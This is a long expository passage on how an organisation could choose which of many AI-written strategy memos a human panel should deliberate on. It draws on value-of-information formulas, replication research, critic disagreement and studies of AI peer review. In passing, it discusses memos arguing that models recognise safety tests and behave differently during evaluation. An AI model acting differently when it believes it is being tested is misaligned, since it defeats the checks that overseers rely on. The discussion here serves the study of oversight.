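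The organisation has to express all gains in the same unit before it can rank them. It can value a grant in money, but it also has to decide how many dollars of grant money a safer release is worth. The formulas take that judgement about what matters as given.

### Measuring how informative a question is

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure the value of answering particular questions about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of accurate prediction) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that they considered at least 10% likely and that would change their estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of these answers. Each branching point is an event that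 may or may not happen, and each path ends in a revised estimate of the risk.

Staff turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters rated all 75, spending about a minute on each, and later spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from two public forecasting platforms.

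The metric is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer to a question would remove on average. For a final outcome U and an event c, it is

[P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c)] / H(U).

D(c) and D(not c) measure how far the person's probability of U would move if c did or did not happen, respectively. Both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. H(U) is the entropy of U, which measures the person's uncertainty about U before learning whether c happened. A score of 0% means that the person would learn nothing about U from the answer, and 100% means that the answer would remove all their uncertainty about U.

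Interview questions with answers due by 2030 scored nine times as high on average as platform questions due by then (p = .025). For questions about 2050 to 2070 the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Most of the interview questions had passed a first screening that used ratings by the same superforecasters, while the researchers had chosen the platform questions mainly for their popularity. The interviews and the screening probably both contributed to the higher scores.

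With a sample of only eight, one person's answers can change an average a lot. The best-scoring question for 2030, with an average score of 3.55%, was whether AI systems would prevent large numbers of people from doing things such as voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster gave this event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which produces a score of 25%. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%. No two questions in the main survey had average scores that differed significantly from each other. The study is some evidence that interviews and screening find more informative questions than popularity does, but it provides very little evidence about how to rank the best ones, which a panel with 20 places would need to do to choose between the twentieth memo and the twenty-first.

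The scores also depend on whose beliefs they measure. Eleven experts who were worried about AI rated some of the same questions. Of the 13 questions that both groups rated, the experts found the one about whether an aligned, generally capable AI would exist by 2070 most informative, while the superforecasters ranked it seventh. Only four to six experts rated each question, and the Forecasting Research Institute has warned against reading too much into any single number. Still, a screener who uses their own beliefs may pick memos that would not move the board. In a small example from the study, five colleagues who knew the experts' views stood in for them during the first screening, but their ratings were a poor guide to what the experts found informative. One question that the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half ranked second among the experts' questions for 2030.

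A high score on this metric does not mean that an answer would improve a decision. In the funding examples, the panel's verdict would remove about 30% of the funder's uncertainty about the argument for the small project and about 24% for the large one, yet the verdict is worth 3.8 in one case and nothing in the other. McCaslin and colleagues measured expected changes in belief about extinction without linking them to any particular choice. They relied on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and propose checking these predictions when the answers start to arrive in 2030.

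### Replication value

Psychologists face a similar shortage when they decide which published studies to repeat. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding what to replicate*, define the replication value of a claim as the most that people could gain by repeating the research behind it:

replication value = value of knowing whether the claim is true × present uncertainty about it.

A claim scores low if nobody needs to know whether it is true, or if earlier studies have already settled it. Researchers often consider both value and uncertainty when choosing studies to replicate. The group reviewed 85 replication reports. Of the 68 that explained the choice of study, 52 mentioned the value of the topic and 51 mentioned uncertainty.

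Isager and colleagues treat replication value as essentially the same as the expected value of perfect information. Perfect information overstates the gain from any real study, because a real study always leaves some uncertainty. They argue that the ranking is still unbiased if the amount of uncertainty a study removes is unrelated to the claim's replication value. The two funding projects show how a ranking can go wrong when a panel's usefulness varies from case to case. If uncertainty is the chance of being wrong and value is the loss from a mistake, the small project scores 0.4 × 20 = 8 and the large one 0.05 × 200 = 10. The large project ranks first, although the panel cannot improve that decision.

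*Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size* (Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens, 2025) proposes a simple formula for applying the idea to thousands of articles. The formula divides an article's average citations per year by the square root of the number of participants in the study. An article with 10 citations a year scores 2 if the study had 25 participants and 0.5 if it had 400. The formula only shortens the list, and researchers then inspect the highest-scoring studies in depth before choosing one to replicate.

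*Thinking beyond RVCN* (Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij, 2025) argues that a formula for choosing which studies to replicate leaves out too much when it uses citations to represent value and sample size to represent uncertainty. Articles can attract citations because they are controversial or badly flawed, and researchers who choose replications also consider methods and feasibility. Pittelkow and colleagues compared the formula with their own earlier selections. They had first used a statistical measure to find results with ambiguous evidence, and then judged those results on qualities such as theoretical importance. In one set of 57 results, the eight they had recommended for replication averaged 0.48 on the formula, while the other 49 averaged 1.38. A screener who kept only the highest scores would have dropped most of their recommendations. In a second set, the averages were close,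 at 0.61 for the recommended results and 0.53 for the others.

In their reply, Isager and colleagues say that the formula is deliberately simple and that the two methods measure different things. For example, one study with 16 and 17 observations in its two conditions had strong statistical evidence that an effect existed, but the size of the effect remained very uncertain. With 303 citations, the study ranks high on their formula but low on a measure based on whether the effect exists. People who agree on importance and uncertainty as criteria can therefore produce very different lists. Nobody knows which replications would have been most useful, so the disagreement does not show which method is better.

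The formula itself is little use for AI-written arguments. A memo about whether tests show that a model is safe has no participants to count, and a memo written this month has had no time to collect citations. Citations also record influence, so they can miss an argument that people have wrongly ignored. *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact* (Bekkers, 2025) would replace citation counts and sample size with the three qualities in its title. For AI-written arguments, screeners would probably have to estimate directly how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do.

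### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows the chance that a conceptual argument is sound. Engineers can measure how often a machine part fails, but a 60% estimate for a memo about future models has no such measurement behind it. Even with data, people can misjudge how settled a question is. FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, part of a handbook on replication, mentions a hypothesis that researchers had claimed to confirm hundreds of times before a large replication effort failed to support it.

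Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it makes examination look pointless. If a funder is 95% sure of an argument that warrants only 60% confidence, they will skip a panel worth 38 on the large project.

Rough estimates can still be useful because many of them lead to the same choice. For the small project, the panel has some value whenever the chance of soundness is between about 18% and 82%. A screener who can't decide between 50% and 70% can send the memo forward if the expected gain per hour is high enough at both figures. If the screener thinks 60% and 95% are equally good estimates, the right figure is their average, 77.5%. The panel is then worth about 8 on the large project, so admitting doubt about a confident estimate can be enough to justify an examination.

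The panel's error rates are also guesses, and they may be harder to improve. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, which could help estimate how many flaws a panel catches. But the planted mistakes would be ones somebody had already thought of, and the panel might do worse on others. Estimating how often it rejects sound arguments would require conceptual arguments that people had good reason to believe were sound.

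Decision-makers may also give a verdict less weight than the calculation assumes. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and discussing the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median worried participant spent 31 hours on the project, and the median sceptic spent 80. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they heard.

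These participants were discussing a distant and very broad question, and the organisers had chosen them because they disagreed strongly. A panel's verdict on one premise of a grant might have more effect. But the sceptics were generally not persuaded by theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. If a board feels the same way, a verdict on a conceptual memo may not affect its vote. Screeners can easily find out by asking board members in advance what they would do if the panel accepted the memo and what they would do if it rejected it.

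### Free information and imperfect reasoners

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who receives information can always ignore it and choose as they would have without it, so they can't expect to do worse. They can expect to do better if some possible finding would make a different option better. This is why the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is never negative.

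Good's proof applies to an ideal reasoner, who has consistent probabilities, revises them correctly after each finding and picks the option with the highest expected value. Such a reasoner also knows how much to trust each source. Real boards may lack that knowledge, and deliberation takes them time and effort. When a panel or a board gives a persuasive argument more weight than it deserves, examining it can make the decision worse.

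For example, suppose the argument for the small project has only a 30% chance of being sound. Without a panel the funder would not pay, and would get 0. The funder believes that the panel catches 70% of unsound arguments and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones, so they expect deliberation to be worth 3.9. But this memo is unusually persuasive, and the panel would in fact catch only 20% of unsound arguments like it. If the funder pays whenever the panel accepts, the true expected result is

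0.3 × 0.9 × 30 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 8.1 − 11.2 = −3.1.

The funder would have done better to leave the memo unread, because they trusted the panel's verdict too much. An ideal reasoner who knew about the panel's weakness would lose nothing. For them, acceptance would raise the chance that the argument is sound only from 30% to about 33%, so they would still decline to pay.

This is especially worrying with AI-written memos if, as Bowkis and colleagues argue, the errors left in them are mainly ones reviewers miss. A panel can reduce the danger by giving its members the best available rebuttal along with the memo. It can also report how reliable it expects its verdict to be, so that a board does not treat every acceptance as equally strong.

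Whether a weak panel does harm also depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the board has already read the persuasive memo and is going to fund the project. With a 30% chance of soundness, funding has a true expected value of −5. The same weak panel would improve this to −3.1 because it would stop some bad projects. A panel that can be fooled is therefore safer to use on arguments that decision-makers are about to follow than on arguments they would otherwise ignore. This is another reason to examine influential memos.

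### The cost of estimating the value

Estimating the value of examining a memo takes time that people could have spent examining it. If eight people each spent 20 minutes rating each of the 500 memos, as the superforecasters did with their smaller set of questions, the ratings would take about 1,333 person-hours, more than the 1,200 the panel has for the month. At one minute per memo, the ratings would take about 67 person-hours. But McCaslin and colleagues found that their one-minute screening only weakly predicted the slower ratings, and reading a memo takes longer than reading a forecasting question.

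The usual approach is to make rough estimates first and careful ones only where they could change the selection. A screener could use the relevance test and a quick estimate of EVPI to reduce the 500 memos to 60. Eight people spending 20 minutes on each of these would need 160 hours, nearly as much time as three deliberations. The careful ratings would be justified only if choosing better among the 60 memos were worth more than holding those three deliberations. One or two raters might be enough for memos that are clearly near the top or the bottom, with all eight rating only those near the cut-off.

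Isager and colleagues make the same comparison for replications. Even replicating a study chosen at random brings some expected gain, so a selection method has to improve on random choice by enough to justify the work it takes. Careful estimates are most likely to be worthwhile when memos differ greatly in value. If a quick look suggests that the best 60 are all worth about the same, the organisation may do better to pick 20 of them at random and give the 160 hours to the panel.

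## Novelty and disagreement as signs that an argument is unsettled

The expected gain from examining a memo depends heavily on how likely its argument is to be sound, which screeners can only guess. They may be able to use novelty and disagreement instead, which are easier to observe. An argument is novel if its content differs from that of arguments people have already examined, and it may be uncertain because it has had little scrutiny. An argument is disputed if critics have looked for flaws in it and reached different verdicts, so its soundness is still unsettled despite their scrutiny.

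Novelty and disagreement are signs only of uncertainty. A memo can be new and disputed without affecting any decision, so screeners should apply the relevance test first. In the earlier example, 100 memos pass that test. If 12 of these rest on a premise nobody has examined, and critics disagree about another 25, the screeners have reduced the 100 candidates to 37 without estimating any probabilities.

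### New wording, new reasoning and new conclusions

Every memo in the invented case is a few days old, so nobody has scrutinised its text. But people may have examined its premises and reasoning many times in other documents. Whether a memo's novelty justifies examining it therefore depends on which part is new.

Suppose the panel has already deliberated on the memo about models that recognise safety tests. A second memo makes the same argument by comparing the model to an exam candidate who has noticed the cameras. Only the wording is new, so the panel's earlier verdict still applies. A screener only needs to check that the comparison hasn't introduced a new assumption.

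A third memo reaches the same conclusion but adds a new premise, that models can learn what the tests look like from published descriptions in their training data. If the panel had rejected the first memo because current models rarely recognised the tests, this premise could reverse its verdict. A new inference, a step from premises to conclusion that nobody has checked, can also reverse a verdict, even when every premise is familiar. Of the kinds of novelty, new premises and inferences are the best reason to examine a memo, because no earlier verdict covers them.

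A fourth memo concludes that the laboratory should stop all behavioural testing. A new conclusion is mainly a reason to look for the new premise or inference that led to it. This memo assumes that the tests have no other use, but they can still reveal faults that a model cannot hide or has no reason to hide. The panel should examine that assumption without repeating its earlier discussion. Familiar conclusions can also rest on unexamined premises, so a screener who reads only the recommendations would overlook the third memo.

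Software that compares a memo's text with earlier texts would probably rate the exam comparison as highly novel. It might rate the third memo as a near-copy of the first, since the two could differ by one sentence. Comparing lists of premises is a better way to judge novelty. Screeners who already keep such lists to trace dependencies between memos can mark every premise and step that a panel has examined and treat the rest as new.

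AI tools already rate originality in bulk. The Scientist's *AI Assistant Tool QED Scores bioRxiv Preprint Quality* reports that the company QED Science scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity. A single score for both would make triage harder, because an original memo of doubtful validity could get the same score as a familiar, well-supported one, and only the first needs a panel. The company found that its scores correlated positively with the rank of the journals that later published almost 3,000 of the preprints. If journal reviewers undervalue originality, this correlation is weak evidence that the tool can detect it.

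Novelty can also be a poor guide to uncertainty. If only one in ten memos with a new premise is sound, the premise is most likely new because other people saw the mistake and didn't write it down. In the earlier funding example, a panel was worth nothing when the argument had a 10% chance of being sound. A critic can quickly remove new premises that are plainly false before novelty counts in a memo's favour.

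### How reviewers treat novel work

Citation research gives some support to the idea that novel work gets little attention at first. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes an analysis of 773,311 research articles indexed in 2001. About 11% were novel, meaning they combined existing knowledge in an unprecedented way, and these articles often received few citations for a long time. Citing an article is different from checking it, but an article that few people cite has probably had few critics.

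When reviewers do look at novel work, they may mark it down. To study this, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) helped run a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field of endocrine disease and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, producing 2,130 evaluations. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

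Highly novel proposals received lower scores, but among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017) similarly argues that when panels select research and development projects, some novelty increases the share of requested funding a project receives, but too much is hard to appreciate and counts against the project.

Boudreau and colleagues randomised who read which proposal but could not randomise how novel the proposals were, so they used statistical controls to separate novelty from other qualities. They could not rule out that highly novel proposals really were worse on average. They think the pattern fits evaluators misunderstanding ideas outside the established way of thinking. If so, adding more evaluators of the same kind would mostly repeat the mistake, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent it.

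Either explanation is a reason to record novelty separately from quality during triage. A screener who gives each memo a single mark out of ten will tend to rank the most novel ones lower. This could happen even if the screener would admit to having little idea whether those memos were sound.

The competition also showed that the choice of critic affects the marks. Evaluators gave scores 1.1 points lower, on a ten-point scale, to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed more faults. Because the assignment was random, Boudreau and colleagues could treat this difference as a causal effect. If a specialist marks one memo and a generalist marks another, a one-point gap may reflect who read them. Having the same critics mark every memo would remove most of this problem, and AI critics make that practical.

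### Why critics disagree

Some disagreement only reflects how generous each critic is. *Research Analysis*, by a data analyst writing as sanand0, compared three AI reviewers whose average scores were 2.3, 4.2 and 3.0 on a six-point scale. Their highest and lowest scores were at least three points apart on 49% of the papers.

Suppose these reviewers gave one memo scores of 2, 4 and 3. Each score is within 0.3 points of that reviewer's average, so all three consider the memo ordinary, even though their scores differ widely. Scores of 4, 3 and 3 would be closer together but would suggest that the reviewers disagree about the memo itself, because the harshest reviewer scored it 1.7 points above its own average and the most generous scored it 1.2 below. Screeners should therefore subtract each reviewer's average from its scores before measuring disagreement.

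The remaining disagreement can have several causes, and a panel helps more with some than with others. For example, a memo might recommend releasing a model to selected customers because this would be "safe enough", with a 1% chance of a serious incident.

One critic may suspect an error, for example that the 1% figure counts the same safeguard twice. Deliberation suits this kind of dispute because the critic can show the calculation and the others can check it and answer. In the puzzle experiments by Trouche and colleagues, one person with the right answer could persuade a group that had agreed on a wrong one. The panel may also find that the safeguards are separate and the objection fails.

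Critics may instead disagree because they read the wording differently. One might take "safe enough" to mean no riskier than the models already on sale, while another takes it to mean that the public would accept the risk. Each may be right about the claim as they understand it. The agent that wrote the memo can restate the claim in minutes and the critics can then mark it again, which is much faster than discovering the ambiguity in a 60-hour deliberation.

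The critics may instead agree about the 1% risk and about what customers would gain, but disagree about whether the gain justifies the risk. The panel can't resolve this by finding a mistake, but it can confirm that no factual dispute remains and return a conditional verdict, such as "release if the board would accept a 1% chance of an incident for this benefit". Discussion may also change someone's values, for instance if they realise that their standard would have forbidden an earlier release they still support. But the board must still decide whether the benefit justifies the risk.

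Screeners can often find out why critics disagree by asking each one to restate the claim, name the first step they reject, and say what they would recommend if that step were true. If the restatements differ, the wording is probably ambiguous. If critics accept the same steps but recommend different options, they probably have different values. If one critic rejects a step that another accepts, one of them may have made a mistake. AI critics could answer these questions for every disputed memo within minutes, but people would have to check a sample of the answers.

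Careful reviewers often disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), pairs of scientists independently rated the same criticisms of research papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 60% of the time on how significant it was. The paper also cites two experiments at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers and the second committee rejected about half of those the first accepted. If critics similarly disagreed about half of the memos, disagreement alone would do little to narrow the list, and screeners would need to know the reason for it.

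Critics who list different flaws do not necessarily disagree. In the same study, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the first reviewer's criticisms. A reviewer may have missed an objection that they would accept if they saw it. A memo is disputed only if a critic has considered another critic's objection and rejected it. Screening therefore needs a second round in which critics respond to each other's objections.

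### Choosing questions by disagreement

Machine-learning researchers have used disagreement to decide what to check since at least 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed query by committee. The method suits problems where examples are plentiful but correct answers are expensive. A researcher trains several models on the same examples, finds a new example on which the models disagree, and pays an expert for the answer. All the models then learn from that answer, and the process repeats.

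A guessing game shows why asking questions on which models disagree saves effort. A hidden threshold between 0 and 100 separates low numbers from high ones, and two models are given only the facts that 20 is low and 80 is high. One model puts the threshold at 40 and the other puts it at 65. Asking about 90 adds no information, because any number above 80 must also be high. The models disagree about 50, so the answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. In the two simple problems that Seung and colleagues analysed, error fell exponentially with the number of questions when they chose questions by disagreement, and much more slowly when they chose them at random.

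The method works there because the models' predictions differ only where their examples leave the answer open, and because the expert is always right. Neither condition holds for memos, since critics also disagree because of wording and values, and a panel can make mistakes. Screeners can apply what they learn from a verdict on one memo to another only if the two memos share a premise or a type of reasoning. And if every model makes the same mistake about an example, the researcher will never ask the expert about it.

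*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) offers a more refined rule. An AI system first assesses several aspects of a document, and the framework then selects a few of them for people to judge as well. People add information when their judgements vary in ways that the AI assessment doesn't predict. The aspects on which the AI system and people differ most are therefore not always the best ones to select. If the system always scores clarity exactly one point too high, anyone can subtract the point, and asking a person would add nothing.

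That variation must also matter to the outcome. In the simplest version of the framework, which assumes linear relationships, the priority of an aspect j is

priority of j = βⱼ² × Var(Hⱼ⊥).

Hⱼ⊥ is the part of the human judgement on aspect j that the AI assessments don't predict, and Var measures how much this part varies between documents. βⱼ measures how strongly this part predicts the final evaluation. Suppose the unpredicted part has a variance of 4 both for the strength of a memo's main premise and for the quality of its formatting. If β is 0.5 for the premise and 0.1 for the formatting, their priorities are 1 and 0.04. People should judge the premise, even though the AI system is equally poor at predicting their judgements of both.

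Tan and colleagues tried the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021. They divided reviewing into ten aspects and used statistical models to predict each paper's average review score on a ten-point scale. Predictions based on assessments from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini alone were off by about 0.70 points on average. Predictions based on human judgements alone, covering all ten aspects, were off by 0.481. Combining the AI assessments with human judgements on three aspects gave an average error of 0.475.

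The rule chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether evidence supported the claims, how original the work was, and how significant it was. Simpler rules did worse. When people judged two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected gap between AI and human scores produced an error 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the main rule did. Choosing aspects by importance alone was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 comparisons. The first of these results is evidence against ranking by disagreement alone, although the disagreement was between AI and human scores, not among several critics.

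Tan and colleagues ran their trial without reviewers. An AI model extracted the human judgements from old reviews, and the scores they predicted came from those same reviews, which probably inflated the results. In a stricter version, they took the judgements from one reviewer and predicted the other reviewers' scores. Human judgements on two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between using AI assessments alone and using all the information. But agreement with past reviewers doesn't show that a paper is right. Tan and colleagues also don't claim to save reviewers time, since a reviewer who comments on three aspects still has to read the whole paper.

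The rule never selected ethics and societal impact, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it. An aspect that reviewers rarely mention shows almost no variation, however much it matters. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations name such aspects in advance and always have people judge them. An organisation could do this for any AI-written memo that proposes reducing human supervision.

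### Conflicts between appeals courts

The US Supreme Court chooses cases partly by whether lower courts disagree. The thirteen federal courts of appeals can interpret the same federal law differently, so that something is legal in one part of the country and illegal in another. The Supreme Court receives roughly 4,000 petitions a year and hears argument in fewer than 80 cases. The considerations for choosing them, listed in its Rule 10, include conflicts between courts of appeals "on the same important matter". Under the same rule, the Court rarely takes a case just because a lower court got the facts wrong or misapplied a legal rule that it stated correctly.

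A conflict between appeals courts is a better sign of an unsettled question than a spread of screening marks, because each court has heard both sides and usually given written reasons. The conflict also has to concern the same question. The side asking for review has an incentive to exaggerate the conflict, and the other side can reply that the courts ruled differently because the facts differed. Screeners could likewise have one critic argue that a dispute about a memo is real and another argue that it comes from wording.

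The justices sometimes leave a conflict unresolved until more appeals courts have ruled, which gives them more reasoning to draw on. If the decision is months away, an organisation could likewise ask for another round of criticism of a disputed memo before it spends 60 person-hours on a panel.

One reason for the Court to resolve conflicts is that people need the law to be the same everywhere, even when either interpretation would be tolerable. This reason doesn't apply to most memos, because disagreement between two critics causes harmful inconsistency only if different teams act on the different views.

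The Supreme Court also takes up questions on which lower courts agree. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), it considered whether investors could sue people who had only assisted in securities fraud. According to the dissent, all eleven appeals courts that had considered the question had said yes. The Supreme Court said no, by five votes to four, after the justices had told the parties to address the question. A rule that selected only conflicts between courts would not have brought the question before the justices, though the case doesn't prove that the eleven courts were wrong.

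### Agreement among critics

A ranking by disagreement puts memos at the bottom when all the critics approve of them. Unanimous approval is reassuring only if the critics tend to miss different flaws.

Suppose three AI critics each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.

Now suppose that 20% of flaws are invisible to all three critics, perhaps because they learned the same mistaken idea from similar training data. Each critic independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all three miss a flaw is now about 20%:

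0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202.

The critics' individual error rates are identical in these situations, so nobody could use them to tell the situations apart. For 1,000 memos with one serious flaw each, the expected results are as follows.

| | All three critics find the flaw | The critics split | No critic finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 343 | 630 | 27 |
| Shared blind spots | 536 | 262 | 202 |

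If 250 of the month's 500 memos contained such a flaw, the critics would unanimously approve about 50 of them instead of about 7, and a panel that examined only disputed memos would never see those 50.

Adding more critics with the same blind spots barely helps, because even a hundred of them would miss 20% of the flaws. A less capable critic with different blind spots would help more. If a fourth critic missed half of all flaws, independently of the other three, the share that everyone missed would fall from 20% to 10%.

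A unanimous rejection can be wrong for the same reason. If all three critics misread the same sentence, they may all reject a sound memo. The organisation would need to audit a random sample of unanimous verdicts to learn how often they are wrong in either direction.

Kim and colleagues found evidence that AI reviewers overlap. Their study used 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with the published human reviews. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as they stood before human review, raising up to five criticisms per paper. 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 human and AI criticisms for correctness, significance and supporting evidence.

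On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper met all three standards, compared with 48.2% of those from the paper's top-rated human reviewer. All three AI reviewers were less accurate than the top-rated humans, with 82% to 86% of their criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the humans. But the AI reviewers' correct criticisms tended to be more significant than the humans'.

The researchers measured overlap by comparing each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers and 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers. An AI model judged whether the criticisms matched, and its judgments agreed with people's on about 93% of a test sample.

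Part of this difference arises because human reviews contained more criticisms, 8.8 on average compared with 4.2 for AI reviews. Two human reviews therefore have about 77 possible pairs of criticisms, and two AI reviews about 18. The percentages correspond to roughly 2.4 matching pairs for the humans and 3.7 for the AI reviewers. The AI reviewers still had more criticisms in common, and these made up a much larger part of what they wrote.

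The share of criticisms that all three AI reviewers missed is more direct evidence that they miss the same things than overlap in the criticisms they raise. Among human criticisms that met all three standards, a single AI reviewer raised 36.3% on average, and the three together raised 59.2%. All three therefore missed about 41%, compared with the 26% (0.637³) expected if they had missed criticisms independently at the average rate.

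The simple model of shared blind spots fits these figures if all three AI reviewers were unable to find about 35% of the criticisms and each independently missed about 44% of the rest. This is only a rough illustration, because the estimates have wide margins of error and the limit of five criticisms must have kept some valid points out of the AI reviews. Still, the models' omissions were not independent, even though the three models came from different companies.

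The overlap between an AI reviewer and a human reviewer was only 5.1%, close to the overlap between two human reviewers. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and 82% of those were correct. A group of human and AI critics should therefore miss fewer flaws than a group of AI models alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers, not replace them.

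### Whether AI critics could examine everything

If AI critics are already as good as people, an organisation might skip triage and have them examine all 500 memos. Recent results make this a serious proposal. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on draft papers. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed 124 papers for which the service had 134 human reviews. The papers included statistical studies, mathematical models and purely qualitative work.

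Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that GPT-5.5, as the judge, preferred the AI review overall in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington also found that the proportion of incorrect claims in the AI reviews was about a third of that in the human reviews. Kim and colleagues had found more errors from AI reviewers than from the best humans, but they used older models, different papers and different human reviewers.

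The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, thinks King and Worthington draw too broad a conclusion from a limited sample. He objects that the judges had not seen the papers and may have rewarded the form of a review more than its substance. GPT-5.5 did make its overall ranking from the reviews alone. But King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI model's style, to test whether style explained the preference, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. It is harder to answer Musgrave's other objection, that good human reviewers concentrate on the few problems that matter most, while a rubric covering many topics may favour a reviewer that comments on everything.

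Another experiment used errors that researchers had planted, so its results don't depend on taste. GeekWeek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports on a preprint in which 15 AI models looked for these errors, such as faulty random assignment, in reports of medical trials. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of them. In a 2008 study that used the same reports, 607 human reviewers found 27%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because nobody had asked those reviewers to list every mistake, and many may have stopped once they had enough reason to reject the paper. Even so, the gap is large, and leaving AI critics out of screening would be unreasonable.

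These results are about research articles and may not fully carry over to conceptual outputs. Medicine has established standards for running trials, so an AI model can check a report against a known list of requirements, but no such list exists for an argument about how a future model will behave after release. In the study by Kim and colleagues, more than half of the scientists' comments about the strengths of AI reviewers concerned statistical and methodological rigour or the inspection of source code. Many memos contain neither data nor code. Another strength, noticing contradictions within a paper, should be just as useful for memos.

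The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they didn't know what specialists in a field regard as normal. For example, they asked particle physicists to publish material that such teams ordinarily keep within the collaboration. Many questions about AI strategy have no settled specialist practice for a critic to learn. This might make the problem less common for memos, or it might leave both human and AI critics without a reliable standard.

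Neither kind of study measures what a panel provides, either. The Harvard service asks reviewers for constructive suggestions and tells them not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard, whereas the panel has to decide whether an argument is sound enough to act on. King and Worthington compared individuals' written reviews, not verdicts reached after discussion, and did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. An AI review could help an author more than any human review and still miss a flaw that should stop a release.

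The comparison is more relevant here than the medical trials are because it includes qualitative papers. If AI reviewers are better on those papers too, they may well write better critiques of strategy memos than most individual readers would. Researchers could test this by following Carlsmith's proposal to plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, if they also measured how often several AI critics miss the same flaw. High average accuracy would not rule out shared blind spots, since each critic in the invented example caught 70% of flaws with or without them.

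Shared mistakes matter more when the same few models review everything. As Times Higher Education reports, King and Worthington warn that AI reviews could push science towards similar arguments and conclusions, because AI models tend to favour conventional ideas. A human reviewer's blind spot affects only the papers that person reads, but an AI critic that can't detect a certain kind of flaw will miss it in all 500 memos. The memos may be especially likely to contain that flaw if the agents that wrote them use the same model as the critic.

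An organisation can use AI critics on every memo without giving up human deliberation. The critics can find straightforward mistakes, flag unclear wording and prepare the strongest objections for the panel. The panel would then spend its time on disputes the critics leave unresolved and on new premises, where the critics have no track record of being right.

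## Turning the criteria into a selection rule

To use these criteria, an organisation needs a procedure for getting from 500 memos to 20 deliberations. It also has to decide what to do when the criteria conflict, for example when a board keeps quoting a memo but would gain little from having it examined.

### From 500 memos to 20 places

Screeners begin by grouping duplicates, so that the panel does not consider the same argument twice. As when judging novelty, they compare premises instead of wording. Each group goes forward as one item, with its clearest memo in front and a note of anything the others add. Screeners should keep doubtful cases apart, because a missed duplicate may waste one place, but if they merge two memos that differ in an important premise, nobody may ever examine that premise. The number of copies should not raise an item's rank, because an agent can write ten versions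 of an argument almost as easily as one.

Suppose grouping leaves 400 distinct arguments. Screeners use the relevance test to match each argument to a decision, then record the decision's date and the verdict that would change the decision. They give any premise that many memos share its own entry, and they put arguments that fail the test on a waiting list. At four minutes per argument, screening takes about 27 hours. In this example, 100 arguments pass.

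AI critics then look for flaws in all 100 arguments and respond to each other's objections. A screener uses the results to estimate roughly how likely each argument is to be unsound, how much harm a wrong choice would do, and how many hours the panel would need. The screener uses these estimates to cut the list to 60, and records influence, novelty and disagreement separately. Two people then spend 20 minutes each on every remaining argument, which takes another 40 hours. The panel can still complete 20 deliberations if other staff do all this work, but only 18 if panel members do it within their 1,200 hours.

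The screeners rank the 60 by expected gain per hour and fill the places one at a time, because two memos can be worth less together than separately. Suppose two memos give different reasons for delaying a release. The panel has a 30% chance of accepting each, independently of the other, and one acceptance is enough to make the board delay, which gains 10 units. Either memo alone is worth 3. Together they are worth

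10 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.7) = 5.1,

so the second adds only 2.1. An unrelated memo worth 2.5 should take the next place, even though it ranked third at the start.

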